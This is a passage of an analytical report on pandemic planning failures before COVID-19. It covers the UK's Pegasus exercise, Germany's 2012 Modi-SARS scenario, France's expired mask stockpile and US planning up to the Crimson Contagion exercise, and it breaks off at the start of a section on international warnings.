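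In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that officials were still evaluating Pegasus and would run its final phase, on recovery, that summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government has promised the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the three main days and well beyond the three months that Hallett recommended. The delay is much closer to that limit if counted from the recovery phase, but lessons about the first weeks of an outbreak will then not be published until those about its aftermath are ready.

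The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, draws on early findings. It came out on 25 March 2026, according to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026), more than seven years after officials first noted that the old one needed a "refresh". The government plans to draft a bill covering all kinds of pandemic, expand stocks of laboratory chemicals and equipment, and help the UK Health Security Agency build mass testing and contact tracing services, according to the trade magazine National Health Executive.

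The strategy sets out capabilities to build by 2030. It is not a pandemic response plan, and the UK Government states that it does not set out operational details or roles. Marsh told the NHS England board in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* that a separate response plan was being prepared before Pegasus. The clearest success after Cygnus was also a document, a draft bill. National testing and tracing will need laboratories, trained staff and money every year until 2030, and officials could again set that work aside when another emergency arises.

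## Germany's coronavirus scenario and France's mask stockpile

In 2012, German officials described a pandemic caused by a close relative of SARS and sent the description to parliament, but did little about it. Their inaction suggests that planning for the wrong virus doesn't fully explain Britain's poor preparation. France did act on its warnings, contrary to the common explanation that governments never did. It had almost two billion masks in 2009, but only about 100 million by the end of 2019.

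### The Modi-SARS scenario

The German government analyses risks to the civilian population and reports to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, every year. For 2012, a committee of ministries chose to analyse an exceptional epidemic and a flood caused by melting snow. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, led the epidemic analysis, with help from the civil protection office, the armed forces and other federal bodies. The government published the results in January 2013 in its *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012*.

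The institute invented a virus called Modi-SARS and gave it almost all the properties of the real SARS virus, changing only how it spread. People with Modi-SARS are infectious from their first symptoms, before they are clearly ill, and this change was enough to turn a containable disease into a pandemic.

In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people at markets in Southeast Asia. Infected travellers reach Germany before WHO's official warning does. One works at a trade fair in a northern city, and another is a student returning to a southern university town after a semester in China. Each infected person infects three others on average. After ten deaths the authorities begin to quarantine contacts, close schools and cancel large events, which reduces the average to 1.6. The institute assumed these measures would work only between day 48 and day 408. It also assumed that survivors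 would be immune for 360 days, until the virus had mutated enough to infect them again, and that a vaccine would take three years.

| Wave | Days | People who fall ill | Ill at the peak, with measures | Ill at the peak, without measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–411 | 29 million | 6 million | 19 million |
| Second | 412–692 | 23 million | 3 million | 6.5 million |
| Third | 693–1,052 | 26 million | 2.3 million | 3.3 million |

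The scenario involves 78 million illnesses in a country of 80 million people, though some people fall ill more than once. About 10% of patients die, so the institute expected at least 7.5 million deaths, and more among people who could not get care. At the first peak, more than 4 million patients would need a hospital bed, but Germany had 500,000, many already occupied. Medical care would collapse across the country. Hospitals, surgeries and public authorities relied on quick deliveries, so the institute also foresaw shortages of medicines, medical devices, protective equipment and disinfectant. It noted that Germany had no guidelines for deciding whom to treat when a pandemic overwhelmed its hospitals, and advised settling the question before a crisis.

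The last two columns of the table show the estimated effect of measures to slow the virus, information that British planners lacked. In the scenario, the measures cut the first peak by two-thirds and delayed it from about day 170 to about day 300. The institute suggested using the extra time to make and distribute protective equipment.

The institute was right about the family of virus, the repeated waves, the closed schools and the shortages. It was far too pessimistic about deaths, mainly because COVID-19 killed about 1% of the people it infected rather than the 10% the scenario assumed, and because vaccines arrived within a year. Germany recorded about 170,000 deaths from the disease in the first three years. The institute also did not foresee how much people without symptoms would spread the virus.

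Germany's risk analysis placed the scenario in likelihood class C, for events expected once in 100 to 1,000 years. That is a 0.1% to 1% chance each year, or roughly 0.5% to 5% over five years. Such low odds are defensible for a disease that kills almost a tenth of the population, but a milder coronavirus pandemic was presumably more likely. At the other extreme, British officials allowed for about 200 deaths from a new coronavirus.

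### An analysis without an owner

German officials separate risk analysis from risk evaluation. The analysis neutrally describes what could happen and sets no priorities. In the evaluation, experts compare the danger with the country's existing capabilities, and politicians then decide which gaps to close. The 2012 report states that an evaluation has to follow but gives no date.

The Bundestag's interior committee put the report on its agenda three times in 2013 and dealt with it on 17 June. In April 2019, nine months before Germany's first case of COVID-19, the federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2017* (2019) reviewed the six analyses completed since 2012. Officials found that the pandemic scenario did the most damage in almost every category except the environment. They wrote that the expert evaluation was "still outstanding" and that their recommendations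 had no direct consequences for the federal budget.

The same review looked for services that the analyses had not yet put through a "stress test", so that later analyses could cover them. It listed firefighting, rescue and drinking water. It left out health care, which Modi-SARS had tested severely, although hospitals had failed that test and it had taken place only on paper.

The constitution helps explain the inaction. The federal government is responsible for protecting civilians in war, while the 16 states handle other disasters, hospital planning and most infection control. The federal agencies that wrote the scenario therefore did not control most of what it called for. They had shown it to the states while writing it, but the states had no obligation to take part. The federal government and the states also disagreed about money. In March 2012 the federal government was still replying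 to the states' demand that it pay for vaccine left over from the 2009 pandemic (Bundesregierung, 2012).

In July 2020 deputies from the Left party asked what had been done in response to the analysis. The federal government (Bundesregierung) answered that it knew of no evaluation or measures by the states. Some states may have acted without its knowledge, because they do not have to report to Berlin on carrying out their pandemic plans. The government cited its own work on the national pandemic plan and a 2017 law on food supplies in a crisis, which drew partly on the analysis. Asked about masks, disinfectant and ventilators, it named no purchases. Officials had revised the pandemic plan partly in light of the analysis, according to the Bundesregierung's *Korrekturmaßnahmen zum Bevölkerungsschutz in Pandemiefällen* (2020), but it remained an influenza plan.

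In 2020, ministers argued in their defence that the scenario had never been a forecast, that preparing for a pandemic was the states' job, and that Modi-SARS differed substantially from the virus that causes COVID-19. All three statements are true. But stockpiling masks does not require a forecast, and a virus milder than Modi-SARS still caused the shortages that the institute had described. The argument about the states' responsibility is stronger, since federal officials could not order a state to build up stocks, but it does not explain why they failed to press the states for an evaluation. The federal and state governments had agreed in 2002 that a strict division of responsibilities was inadequate for dangers of national importance, and in March 2020 parliament took only weeks to give the federal government wider powers.

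The head of an association of disinfectant manufacturers told German television that the 2012 analysis had never reached its members. The government replied that it had always been public. On 5 February 2020 Achim Theiler, who ran a company selling hygiene products, emailed the health minister, Jens Spahn, to warn that buyers were buying up masks. He got no answer, because the government does not generally reply to open letters, but officials discussed supplies with manufacturers nine days later. An internal briefing published by FragDenStaat, a freedom-of-information website, shows that at around this time the Robert Koch Institute considered the health system well prepared for possible infections. The institute had described the system's collapse in 2012, but it was now considering only a few imported cases.

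### Laboratories and intensive care beds

Germany still fared better than France in the first year. By early December 2020 France had recorded more than 50,000 deaths from COVID-19, while Germany, with a larger population, had recorded about 20,000. Part of the difference may have been luck, but Germany also had more laboratory capacity and about twice as many intensive care beds per person.

Germany did not owe its testing capacity or its intensive care beds to the Modi-SARS analysis. Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin had studied coronaviruses for years and published a test in January 2020, which a large network of private and hospital laboratories could use. The 2012 analysis mentions laboratories only to say that they would still be able to work, and does not propose mass testing. Germany already had a large number of intensive care beds before 2012, because of state planning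 and the way it pays its hospitals. The national register of free beds dates from 2020. In its July answer the government reported that 37% were free, but this was during a summer lull and is little guide to how the country would have coped at a peak.

French scientists had also developed a test early. *Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ*, the report of the French Senate's inquiry (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), attributes the slow start to testing to years of underinvestment in molecular biology, a tight world market for supplies and the lack of an explicit target for mass testing. Officials had also thought the disease was similar to influenza, so they had not expected large-scale testing to be useful. This supports the view that planning for the wrong virus did harm. But German planners had used a coronavirus scenario and did not plan mass testing either, so choosing a better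 scenario would not have been enough.

### France's two billion masks

The French government's 2008 white paper on defence and national security also described a pandemic as possible within 15 years and warned that it could disrupt the normal working of the country and its institutions. The 2013 edition warned of a highly lethal pandemic caused by a virus that had jumped from animals or escaped from a laboratory. The government had already started buying supplies, though neither white paper was a plan for doing so.

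After SARS and the spread of H5N1 avian influenza, France began building a large reserve of masks. In 2007 parliament created an agency, EPRUS, to manage health stockpiles and a reserve of medical staff. By 2009 the state held almost two billion masks, according to the Sénat. The two main kinds were surgical masks, which mostly stop the wearer from infecting others, and FFP2 masks, which protect the wearer better because they fit tightly and filter the air.

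The French state ran down its FFP2 masks first, from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. Officials cited two documents to justify this. In July 2011 the public health council distinguished strategic stocks, which the state would manage, from "tactical" supplies, and recommended FFP2 masks for a narrower range of health workers. In 2013 the office that coordinates defence and national security wrote that employers were responsible for protecting their own staff, which left hospitals and companies to decide whether to store masks.

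Deroche and colleagues point out that neither document called for getting rid of the national stock. The council had expressly recommended that the state keep both kinds of mask, and the 2013 policy was not binding. Making employers responsible was reasonable in itself, since a hospital knows better than a ministry what its staff need and can use masks before they expire. But the state did not check whether hospitals had bought any. A separate inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, also questioned the exclusion of health workers from the national stock.

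### The stock that expired

Surgical masks lasted longer. When François Bourdillon took over Santé publique France, the new public health agency that absorbed EPRUS in 2016, the stock included 750 million of them. Bourdillon told the Assemblée nationale that most dated from 2005 to 2009 and some from as early as 2002. By then the stock was meant for the general population rather than health workers.

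According to the deputy Wulfranc, in *Covid-19 : un stock stratégique de masques de protection insuffisant*, the health ministry asked in November 2016 for an expert opinion on whether the old masks still worked and how many the country needed, and the agency published it only in May 2019. The experts, led by the infectious disease specialist Jean-Paul Stahl, had submitted their report in August 2018, recommending about a billion masks, or 20 million boxes of 50.

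Inspectors found that about 610 million masks did not meet a quality standard introduced in 2014. On 26 September 2018 Bourdillon wrote to Jérôme Salomon, the director general of health, recommending a stock of around a billion masks. He also warned that 95% of the agency's antiviral drugs had expired. A member of the Assemblée nationale later read out the letter.

About 99 million usable masks were left. Of these, 63 million were due to expire in 2019 and 30 million in 2020, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Masques, un scandale français*. That would leave only 6 million in date at the end of 2020. In October Salomon ordered 50 million new masks, fewer than the number expiring in 2019, and another 50 million if the budget allowed.

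At the end of 2019, France had about 100 million surgical masks, about one and a half per inhabitant, and almost no FFP2 masks. Doctors identified the country's first three COVID-19 cases on 24 January 2020.

The timing only partly supports blaming this collapse on the ridicule of the 2009 swine flu vaccine order. FFP2 masks began to disappear soon afterwards, but the state still had 754 million surgical masks at the end of 2017. It lost most of them because they were old and failed an inspection, and officials then decided not to replace them.

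### The officials' defence

The senators held Salomon directly responsible for the shortage and found that the health minister, Agnès Buzyn, had not known of the decision. They also examined emails about the experts' report, whose conclusions Santé publique France had changed before publication at Salomon's request. The revised version called the billion masks a "need" instead of a "stock". The change mattered because a country can meet a need by ordering masks during a pandemic, without storing them beforehand.

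Ministers and Salomon said that France had moved to a rolling stock, in which the state continually uses and replaces masks. This is a sensible way to keep masks from expiring, which is what happened to the old stock. But the senators rejected it as an explanation for having so few masks, because a rolling stock can be as large as a static one. The National Assembly's inquiry found that the new policy took too little account of a possible break in supply. This was a serious omission because every country wants masks at once in a pandemic, and much of the world's supply comes from China.

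Buzyn blamed Santé publique France for how it managed the stock (Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Pénurie de masques : Buzyn accuse Santé publique France*). Bourdillon thought that several of the people involved had not really believed masks were useful for the general public (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru*). That doubt is probably the best defence of Salomon's decision, because the evidence on masks for healthy people was weak in 2018. It does not excuse the shortage among doctors, nurses and care workers, whose need for protection nobody disputed. The state had left employers to supply their masks and had few to offer when the employers ran out.

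Cost is a less convincing excuse for not rebuilding the stockpile. The senators calculated that bringing it back to a billion surgical masks in October 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis. If masks last five years, maintaining a stock of a billion costs €5 million to €6 million a year, plus storage. By 15 June 2020 the state had ordered 3.9 billion masks of all kinds for €2.8 billion.

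German hospitals and surgeries also ran short of masks in the spring of 2020. Health workers in both countries had to wait for deliveries from abroad, because Germany had not bought a national reserve despite documenting the danger, and France had not renewed the reserve it had.

More of France's masks have since expired. In late 2022 it destroyed 100 million that it had imported from China at the start of the pandemic. The education ministry had received them and decided to destroy them, according to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale. The health ministry says that Santé publique France now buys masks regularly and manages the stock actively. But French manufacturers told a member of the Assemblée nationale that they were keeping only 20% of their production capacity for lack of orders.

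## US federal pandemic planning from 2005 to Crimson Contagion

The United States repeated both the French and the German mistakes. It did not replace the masks it had bought for a pandemic after using them, and it fixed few of the weaknesses it had documented in detail. It also spent heavily on vaccines, and that part of the planning worked much better.

### The strategy of November 2005

The federal government had sought money to secure vaccine for a pandemic since at least February 2003. The problem became more obvious in October 2004, when the country lost half its seasonal influenza vaccine to a production failure at one plant. A year later H5N1 avian influenza reached Europe, just after Hurricane Katrina had shown how badly the government handled a large disaster. On 1 November 2005 President George W. Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for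 $7.1 billion in emergency money.

The White House's *Safeguarding America Against Pandemic Influenza* (2005) describes three goals: detecting outbreaks before they spread around the world, stockpiling and developing vaccines and drugs, and preparing federal, state and local authorities to respond. SARS gets one sentence, as a hint of what a modern pandemic could do. The request broke down as follows:

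| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Faster vaccine production, using cells instead of eggs | $2.8 billion |
| Buying influenza vaccine | $1.519 billion |
| Stockpiling antiviral drugs | $1.029 billion |
| Developing new treatments and vaccines | $800 million |
| Preparing all levels of government | $644 million |
| Detecting and containing outbreaks | $251 million |

About 87% of the money was for vaccines and drugs, while $100 million, or 1.4%, was to help states complete and practise their own plans.

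Congress granted $3.8 billion for pandemic influenza in December 2005 and $2.3 billion the following June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007), the funds that Congress set aside specifically for pandemic influenza at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fell from $5.7 billion in the 2006 budget year to $100 million in 2007, which also had to cover other emerging diseases. Bush vetoed a war-funding bill that contained another $625 million, and Congress left the money out of the version he signed. In November 2007 he vetoed a health budget with $764 million for pandemic influenza. HHS may have paid for some pandemic work from its general budget, so actual spending probably fell less steeply.

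HHS used the emergency money to help pay for a cell-culture vaccine plant in North Carolina, and the federal government and the states set out to buy enough antivirals for about a quarter of the population. A December 2006 law created a preparedness office within HHS and an agency, BARDA, to pay companies to develop vaccines and drugs that had no commercial market.

The planners also considered how to slow a virus without medicine. In February 2007 the CDC published guidance that combined measures such as isolating the sick, keeping their households at home, cancelling gatherings and, in the worst pandemics, closing schools for up to 12 weeks. Part of the evidence came from 1918, when cities that acted early tended to have lower peaks of deaths. The aim was to delay and flatten the epidemic until a vaccine arrived, not to stop it. The guidance still went well beyond the British strategy of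 2011, which was based on the assumption that local restrictions would achieve little.

### The masks that nobody replaced

The Strategic National Stockpile is a federal reserve of drugs and medical supplies for emergencies. It includes N95 respirators, close-fitting masks similar to the European FFP2. Emergency funding in 2006 paid for 104 million N95s and 52 million surgical masks, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in The Daily Signal's *After Last Pandemic, Task Force Advised Obama to Avert Shortage of Masks*. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, officials released more than 85 million N95s in the stockpile's largest deployment until then.

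Manufacturers asked for immediate restocking that same year, as The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* recounts. In 2010 an association of state health officials made the same recommendation in a report that the CDC had funded. The Obama administration did ask for more money. ProPublica followed the request through Congress:

- **2011:** The administration asked for $655 million for the stockpile. The House bill offered $522.5 million and the Senate bill $561 million. They settled on $534 million, 10% less than the year before.
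- **2012:** With automatic spending cuts approaching, the administration itself asked for only $486 million. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, told a hearing that the CDC would give priority to replacing expiring products such as smallpox vaccines and anthrax treatments.
- **2013:** The administration again proposed less than the 2012 level, and warned that fewer people might receive treatment in an influenza pandemic.

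ProPublica blames the stockpile's reduced funding on budget fights between President Obama and congressional Republicans. If Congress had kept funding at its 2010 level, the stockpile would have received $321 million more by the end of Obama's presidency. Denny Rehberg, the Republican chair of the responsible House subcommittee, replied that nobody could have predicted the need. This is a poor defence, because Congress cut the emergency reserve's funding two years after its largest use.

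But a shortage of money does not fully explain the missing masks. From 2015 to 2021 HHS committed nearly $5 billion, apart from COVID-19 funds, to medical supplies for the stockpile. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most of it went on supplies for anthrax and smallpox. Even at a dollar each, a high price before 2020, 85 million N95s would have cost less than 2% of that total. Under President Trump, Congress gave the stockpile more every year than he requested, but officials still did not rebuild the mask supply. Their reason was that a small company that makes an anthrax drug may have no customer but the government, whereas anyone could buy masks in normal times. As in France, officials overlooked how hard masks are to buy once a pandemic has begun.

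By January 2020 the stockpile held about 12.5 million N95s, many of them expired, according to *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In February the health secretary, Alex Azar, told senators that there were 30 million masks and that the country needed at least 300 million, according to CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year*. The 30 million figure probably included surgical masks.

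Both numbers were tiny compared with the CDC's estimate several years earlier that health workers would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion respirators in a pandemic. If officials had replaced all 85 million, the stockpile would have held about 3% to 6% of that amount. Former managers quoted in The Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books* say the stockpile was never meant to equip the whole country for months. Restocking would have helped the hardest-hit hospitals through the first weeks, but the country also needed factories that could quickly increase production. PBS found that several administrations had missed chances to invest in such factories and had relied on Chinese supplies instead.

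### Ebola and the White House playbook

In September 2014 doctors in Dallas diagnosed a traveller from Liberia with Ebola, and two of the nurses who treated him caught it. Obama appointed Ron Klain as White House coordinator, and Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency funds. Only $165 million of that went to the CDC's emergency preparedness programmes, which included the stockpile.

The National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and security policy, completed a study of the Ebola response in July 2016. Christopher Kirchhoff, who wrote it, warned that an airborne disease that spread before symptoms appeared could be far more dangerous than Ebola. That warning described COVID-19 better than most influenza plans did. He recommended that the government plan for an epidemic ten to a hundred times as difficult as Ebola.

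Federal agencies acted on some lessons, but took about four years to deal with one of the narrower problems. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) notes that hospitals and waste companies had struggled to dispose of contaminated material from Ebola patients, and that federal agencies issued a plan for this in 2019.

The NSC staff also wrote a 69-page playbook in 2016 for the early response to dangerous new diseases. It mostly lists questions and decisions for each stage of an outbreak, along with the agencies responsible. One question is whether health workers have enough protective equipment. If so, officials should work out what would signal that supplies were running out; if not, they should consider releasing the national stockpile. The playbook covers novel coronaviruses as well as influenza, so it suited COVID-19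 better than the 2005 strategy.

Politico published the playbook in March 2020. Trump administration officials replied that it was out of date and that newer plans had replaced it. Several newer plans did exist, including a 2017 annex on biological incidents and a 2018 pandemic plan, both of which put HHS in charge with support from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The playbook could have prompted officials to ask about masks and tests in January, but it could not have supplied them.

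The most ambitious new document, the National Biodefense Strategy of September 2018, was the first to cover natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together. Congress had ordered it two years earlier, and it set up a steering committee chaired by the health secretary. But in February 2020, GAO reported that agencies had no clear process for making joint decisions or enforcing them. Officials from two agencies later said they had relied on the 2005 influenza strategy early in the COVID-19 response because nothing had formally replaced it.

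### Did the White House close its pandemic office?

After the Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration set up an NSC directorate for global health security and biodefense. In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's new national security adviser, merged it with the directorates for arms control and weapons of mass destruction. The head of the health directorate, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the government, and nobody replaced him.

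Beth Cameron, who had run the directorate under Obama, argued in March 2020 that the merger had removed the people whose job was to watch for the next pandemic and push departments to prepare for it. She wrote that the government responded to COVID-19 more slowly without them. Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate from July 2018, replied a few days later that nobody had dissolved the office. He said that the NSC had grown too large, that the biodefense experts had kept working, and that combining related subjects had made the team stronger.

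The two accounts are compatible on the facts. The White House no longer had a senior official who worked only on pandemics, but most of the work continued. The biodefense strategy came out four months after the merger, and the NSC took part in the large pandemic exercise of 2019. NSC staff also warned of the danger early in 2020. The Senate committee's investigators found that in late January the deputy national security adviser relayed Chinese scientists' accounts of uncontrolled spread, about half of it from people without symptoms, and that these reached the president immediately.

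That makes it hard to blame the merger for a lack of warning. Cameron's argument is stronger for the quiet period before an outbreak. A senior official with a single subject could have pressed HHS in 2018 and 2019 to settle who was in charge or to rebuild the mask stock. Ziemer might not have succeeded, though, since the stock had stayed low while the directorate existed.

### How bad did officials expect a pandemic to be?

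The federal government had its own counterpart to Britain's classified assessment. In the pandemic entry of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft that compares hazards across the country, officials estimated that an influenza pandemic occurs once every 10 to 60 years, with a best estimate of 30. At one in 30 years, the chance over five years is about 15%. The CDC supplied the estimates of likelihood, illness and death. The best estimate of deaths is a simple product:

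- 307 million people × 25% falling ill × 0.2% of the sick dying ≈ 154,000 deaths

The estimates, which are all for a pandemic without countermeasures, range from 77,000 to 230,000 deaths and from $71 billion to $180 billion in direct economic losses. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans despite lockdowns and vaccines.

The draft avoids one fault of the British register by separating the chance of a pandemic from the chance of a severe one. It gives a pandemic about a 10% chance of being severe, which works out at roughly one severe pandemic every 300 years, or a 1.7% chance over five years. Its main scenario, though, resembles the moderate pandemic of 1957, so a reader who looked only at the headline figures would have missed the worse possibility. The entry is titled "Human Pandemic Outbreak" but covers only influenza. According to the entry, the 2009 pandemic, the mildest on record,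 killed more Americans than any other natural disaster or accident in the assessment.

In September 2019 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated much higher US losses from an influenza pandemic, between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion, with more than half a million deaths in its worst scenario. This range is not directly comparable with the 2015 draft's, because the council included a money value for the lives lost, while the draft counted only a year of lost spending for each death. The council wanted to show that faster vaccine production was worth paying for. The same month, Trump signed an executive order on modernising influenza vaccines, which among other things told HHS to estimate the cost of expanding domestic production.

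### Crimson Contagion

By then HHS had rehearsed a pandemic on the scale of the economists' worst case. Crimson Contagion was a series of exercises that began in January 2019 with a discussion inside HHS and ended with a simulated response from 13 to 16 August. The final exercise involved 12 states, 19 federal bodies, 87 hospitals, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, more than 100 private organisations and 15 Native American tribes and pueblos.

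HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 avian influenza, fly out of Lhasa and carry it home to several countries. The first US case detected is in Chicago. The exercise picks up the scenario 47 days later, when WHO has declared a pandemic and forecasters expect 110 million Americans (a third of the population) to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 (about one in 190 of those who fall ill) to die. The stockpiled vaccine does not match the virus, though officials can use it as a first dose to prepare the immune system for a better one.

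#### Authority and money

A 2016 presidential directive allowed HHS to lead the response to a pandemic but gave it no way to assign work to other departments or pay them for it. A 2003 directive put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of domestic emergencies. Before the final exercise, officials disagreed about whether HHS led the whole response or only the medical side, with FEMA leading the rest. They used the second arrangement in the exercise, and many participants were unsure whom to report to. Both directives predated the 2018 merger, so the merger did not cause the confusion, although a White House official with enough authority might have cleared it up.

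FEMA normally pays for disaster response from a relief fund that becomes available when the president makes a declaration under the Stafford Act. The act's definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics, and it was unclear whether the law covered them. HHS had little emergency money of its own. It estimated that it would immediately need more than $10 billion to secure vaccines and other supplies. It also estimated that money from a special request to Congress could take two months or more to become available, and other countries would buy the masks in the meantime.

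The CDC advised schools to delay opening for six weeks, but Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week, and many children relied on school for hot meals. States were therefore less willing to follow the advice until they knew federal emergency funding was coming.

#### Supplies and data

HHS found that the country could not make enough vaccines, masks, needles or syringes for a severe pandemic, and that imports would not fill the gap. Participants did not know whether they could increase production by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. States had no standard form for requesting supplies, so they wrote their requests as essays. Some got no reply and sent duplicates. At least one asked for the ventilators it believed were already reserved for it, and HHS refused.

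HHS and FEMA used separate computer systems that could not exchange data, so staff copied entries by hand from one to the other. On the second day, both agencies sent the White House briefings, which contained different information. Federal officials asked some states for a live count of ventilators in use, which those states did not track.

Some parts of the exercise did go well. The NSC held a virtual meeting with 24 of the 29 agencies it had invited, without serious technical problems. State officials found the CDC's conference calls useful. HHS and FEMA also agreed on the main decisions leaders would face and the information they would need for each.

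Like Exercise Cygnus in Britain, Crimson Contagion began too late in its imaginary pandemic to test the response to the first weeks. The organisers also chose a disease for which tests and antivirals existed. So nobody practised coping with a lack of tests, which was the first problem in 2020, when the CDC's faulty test kits delayed testing by at least three weeks. GAO found that HHS had not rehearsed bringing Americans home from an infected country either. When the first flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, HHS agencies did not know who was in charge.

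### What officials could have fixed in time

HHS had a draft report on the exercise by October 2019. That month, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States the best-prepared country in the world. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official responsible for preparedness, signed the report's foreword on 9 December, and the final version is dated January 2020. The United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 21 January, 158 days after the exercise ended.

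HHS officials told GAO that they had not been able to address the findings because they were busy responding to COVID-19, and FEMA officials gave a similar reason. This is a fair explanation for not acting on the final report, but less so for not acting on the findings, which participants had known about since August. Although some of the problems needed years of work, officials could have resolved others by making a decision.

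| Finding from August 2019 | What happened in 2020 | Could officials have fixed it by January? |
|---|---|---|
| HHS was supposed to lead but could not direct other departments | The lead passed from HHS to the vice president on 26 February and to FEMA on 19 March | Mostly: the president could have settled who led, though new funding powers needed Congress |
| Nobody knew whether the Stafford Act covered a pandemic | Trump used it on 13 March, more than seven weeks after the first case | Yes, with a legal opinion |
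| HHS needed more than $10 billion at once | Its two emergency funds were nearly empty, and the White House asked Congress for money on 24 February | Partly: officials could have drafted the request, but only Congress could create a fund |
| The country could not make enough protective equipment | HHS signed the first large contracts on 21 March, and deliveries began in May | Partly: officials could have placed orders or reserved capacity, but not built an industry |
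| States had no standard way to request supplies | Officials distributed equipment by population and not by need until 19 April | Yes: FEMA already had a suitable form, and officials could have agreed a method for sharing out supplies |
| HHS and FEMA systems could not exchange data | Several states sent in data by fax | No, apart from agreeing on a common template |

The fears about funding were partly wrong. Congress passed its first COVID-19 package within two weeks of the request, not the two months feared. The longer delay came before the request, as Azar told the Senate committee that he had raised the need for a large sum with the White House budget office in early February. HHS had also thought a nationwide Stafford Act declaration unlikely, and the exercise had identified legal uncertainty as an obstacle. In practice, the obstacle was largely Trump's reluctance to act, and he issued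 the declaration as soon as he decided to.

Five months of hard work would therefore have produced a clearer chain of command, a prepared funding request and some early mask orders. These might have saved several weeks in February and March 2020, when infections were multiplying. They would not have given the country a working test or made the president describe the danger accurately to the public.

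### The same findings for ten years

Most of the problems existed before 2019. GAO counted 74 biological exercises between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department or agency. Of the 71 with a known scenario, 24 involved a deliberate attack, 22 involved natural influenza, 13 involved another natural disease in people, and 12 involved diseases of animals or plants. US exercises therefore focused less on influenza than Britain's did, although the Senate committee's staff found that US pandemic plans focused too narrowly on influenza.

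GAO examined 19 after-action reports in detail, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks. The reports described 155 problems that concerned more than one department. Of these, 54 were about coordinating the response and its supplies, 52 were about sharing information, and 22 were about plans and capabilities. The same kinds of problems came up throughout the ten years. After an anthrax exercise in 2010, officials reported that states did not know what information each federal agency wanted, and HHS found the same problem nine years later.

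Agencies may have acted on problems that later recurred. GAO's sample was not representative, and its auditors did not check whether agencies had corrected each problem. New officials can also repeat a mistake that their predecessors had learned to avoid. However, when GAO asked what agencies had done about the long-standing problems, officials from two departments mainly pointed to new plans. No one compared exercise results across departments to find common causes. GAO could not obtain an after-action report or similar record for 32 of the 74 exercises. In some cases nobody had written one, and in others the agency could not find it or did not know who had the authority to release it.

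GAO recommended that the four main departments jointly set priorities for exercises and track the results. That would help with problems no single department can solve, such as deciding who leads, but less with the gap in mask supplies, because HHS knew how large it was and who was responsible for it.

### What the planning achieved

The vaccines are the best evidence that federal planning was worth the money. American regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to develop and buy vaccines, drew on BARDA's staff and experience. Government scientists had learned from studying the MERS virus how to stabilise the protein that most of the leading vaccines used. The Senate committee's staff, who criticise almost everything else about the early response, call Warp Speed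 a resounding success and credit earlier investment in research.

In 2005, planners put most of their hopes in growing influenza vaccine in cells, but the first two COVID-19 vaccines used messenger RNA, a technology that barely figured in their plans. The federal money mattered more for the agencies, contracts and expertise it created than for the particular factories it paid for. HHS later supported a plant in Baltimore as a reserve for pandemics, but in 2021 workers there contaminated a batch that would have made about 15 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine.

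The 2007 guidance on school closures and gatherings also helped, because state officials could work from it in March 2020. The antivirals did not work against a coronavirus. Overall, the planning was strongest on developing products, which the government could pay companies to do, and weakest on maintaining ordinary supplies and deciding in advance who would be in charge.

In December 2022, Congress tried to settle who was responsible for pandemic preparedness by creating a permanent White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The second Trump administration left the office without staff in 2025, and apparently nobody was running it at the start of 2026. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the NSC, resigned in July 2025. HHS also announced plans to move the preparedness office that had run Crimson Contagion into the CDC. *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*,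 a commentary from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, argues that weakened health agencies and disrupted research funding could leave the country less prepared than it was a few years ago.

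## Warnings from international panels after Ebola and from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board

Between 2011 and 2019, international panels told nearly every government in the world that it was not ready for a severe pandemic, and often gave specific advice on what to do. The panels had even less control over preparation than the American officials who wrote up Crimson Contagion, because they had no money to spend on it and no power over anyone who did.

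### The 2011 review

The International Health Regulations are the treaty that requires states to detect, report and respond to outbreaks that may cross borders. WHO's member states called for a thorough revision in 1995 but finished it only after SARS, and the new version came into force in June 2007. It requires every state to build "core capacities" such as disease surveillance and laboratories, originally by 2012. It also lets WHO's director-general declare a public health emergency of international concern, which was WHO's highest level of alert until 2025.

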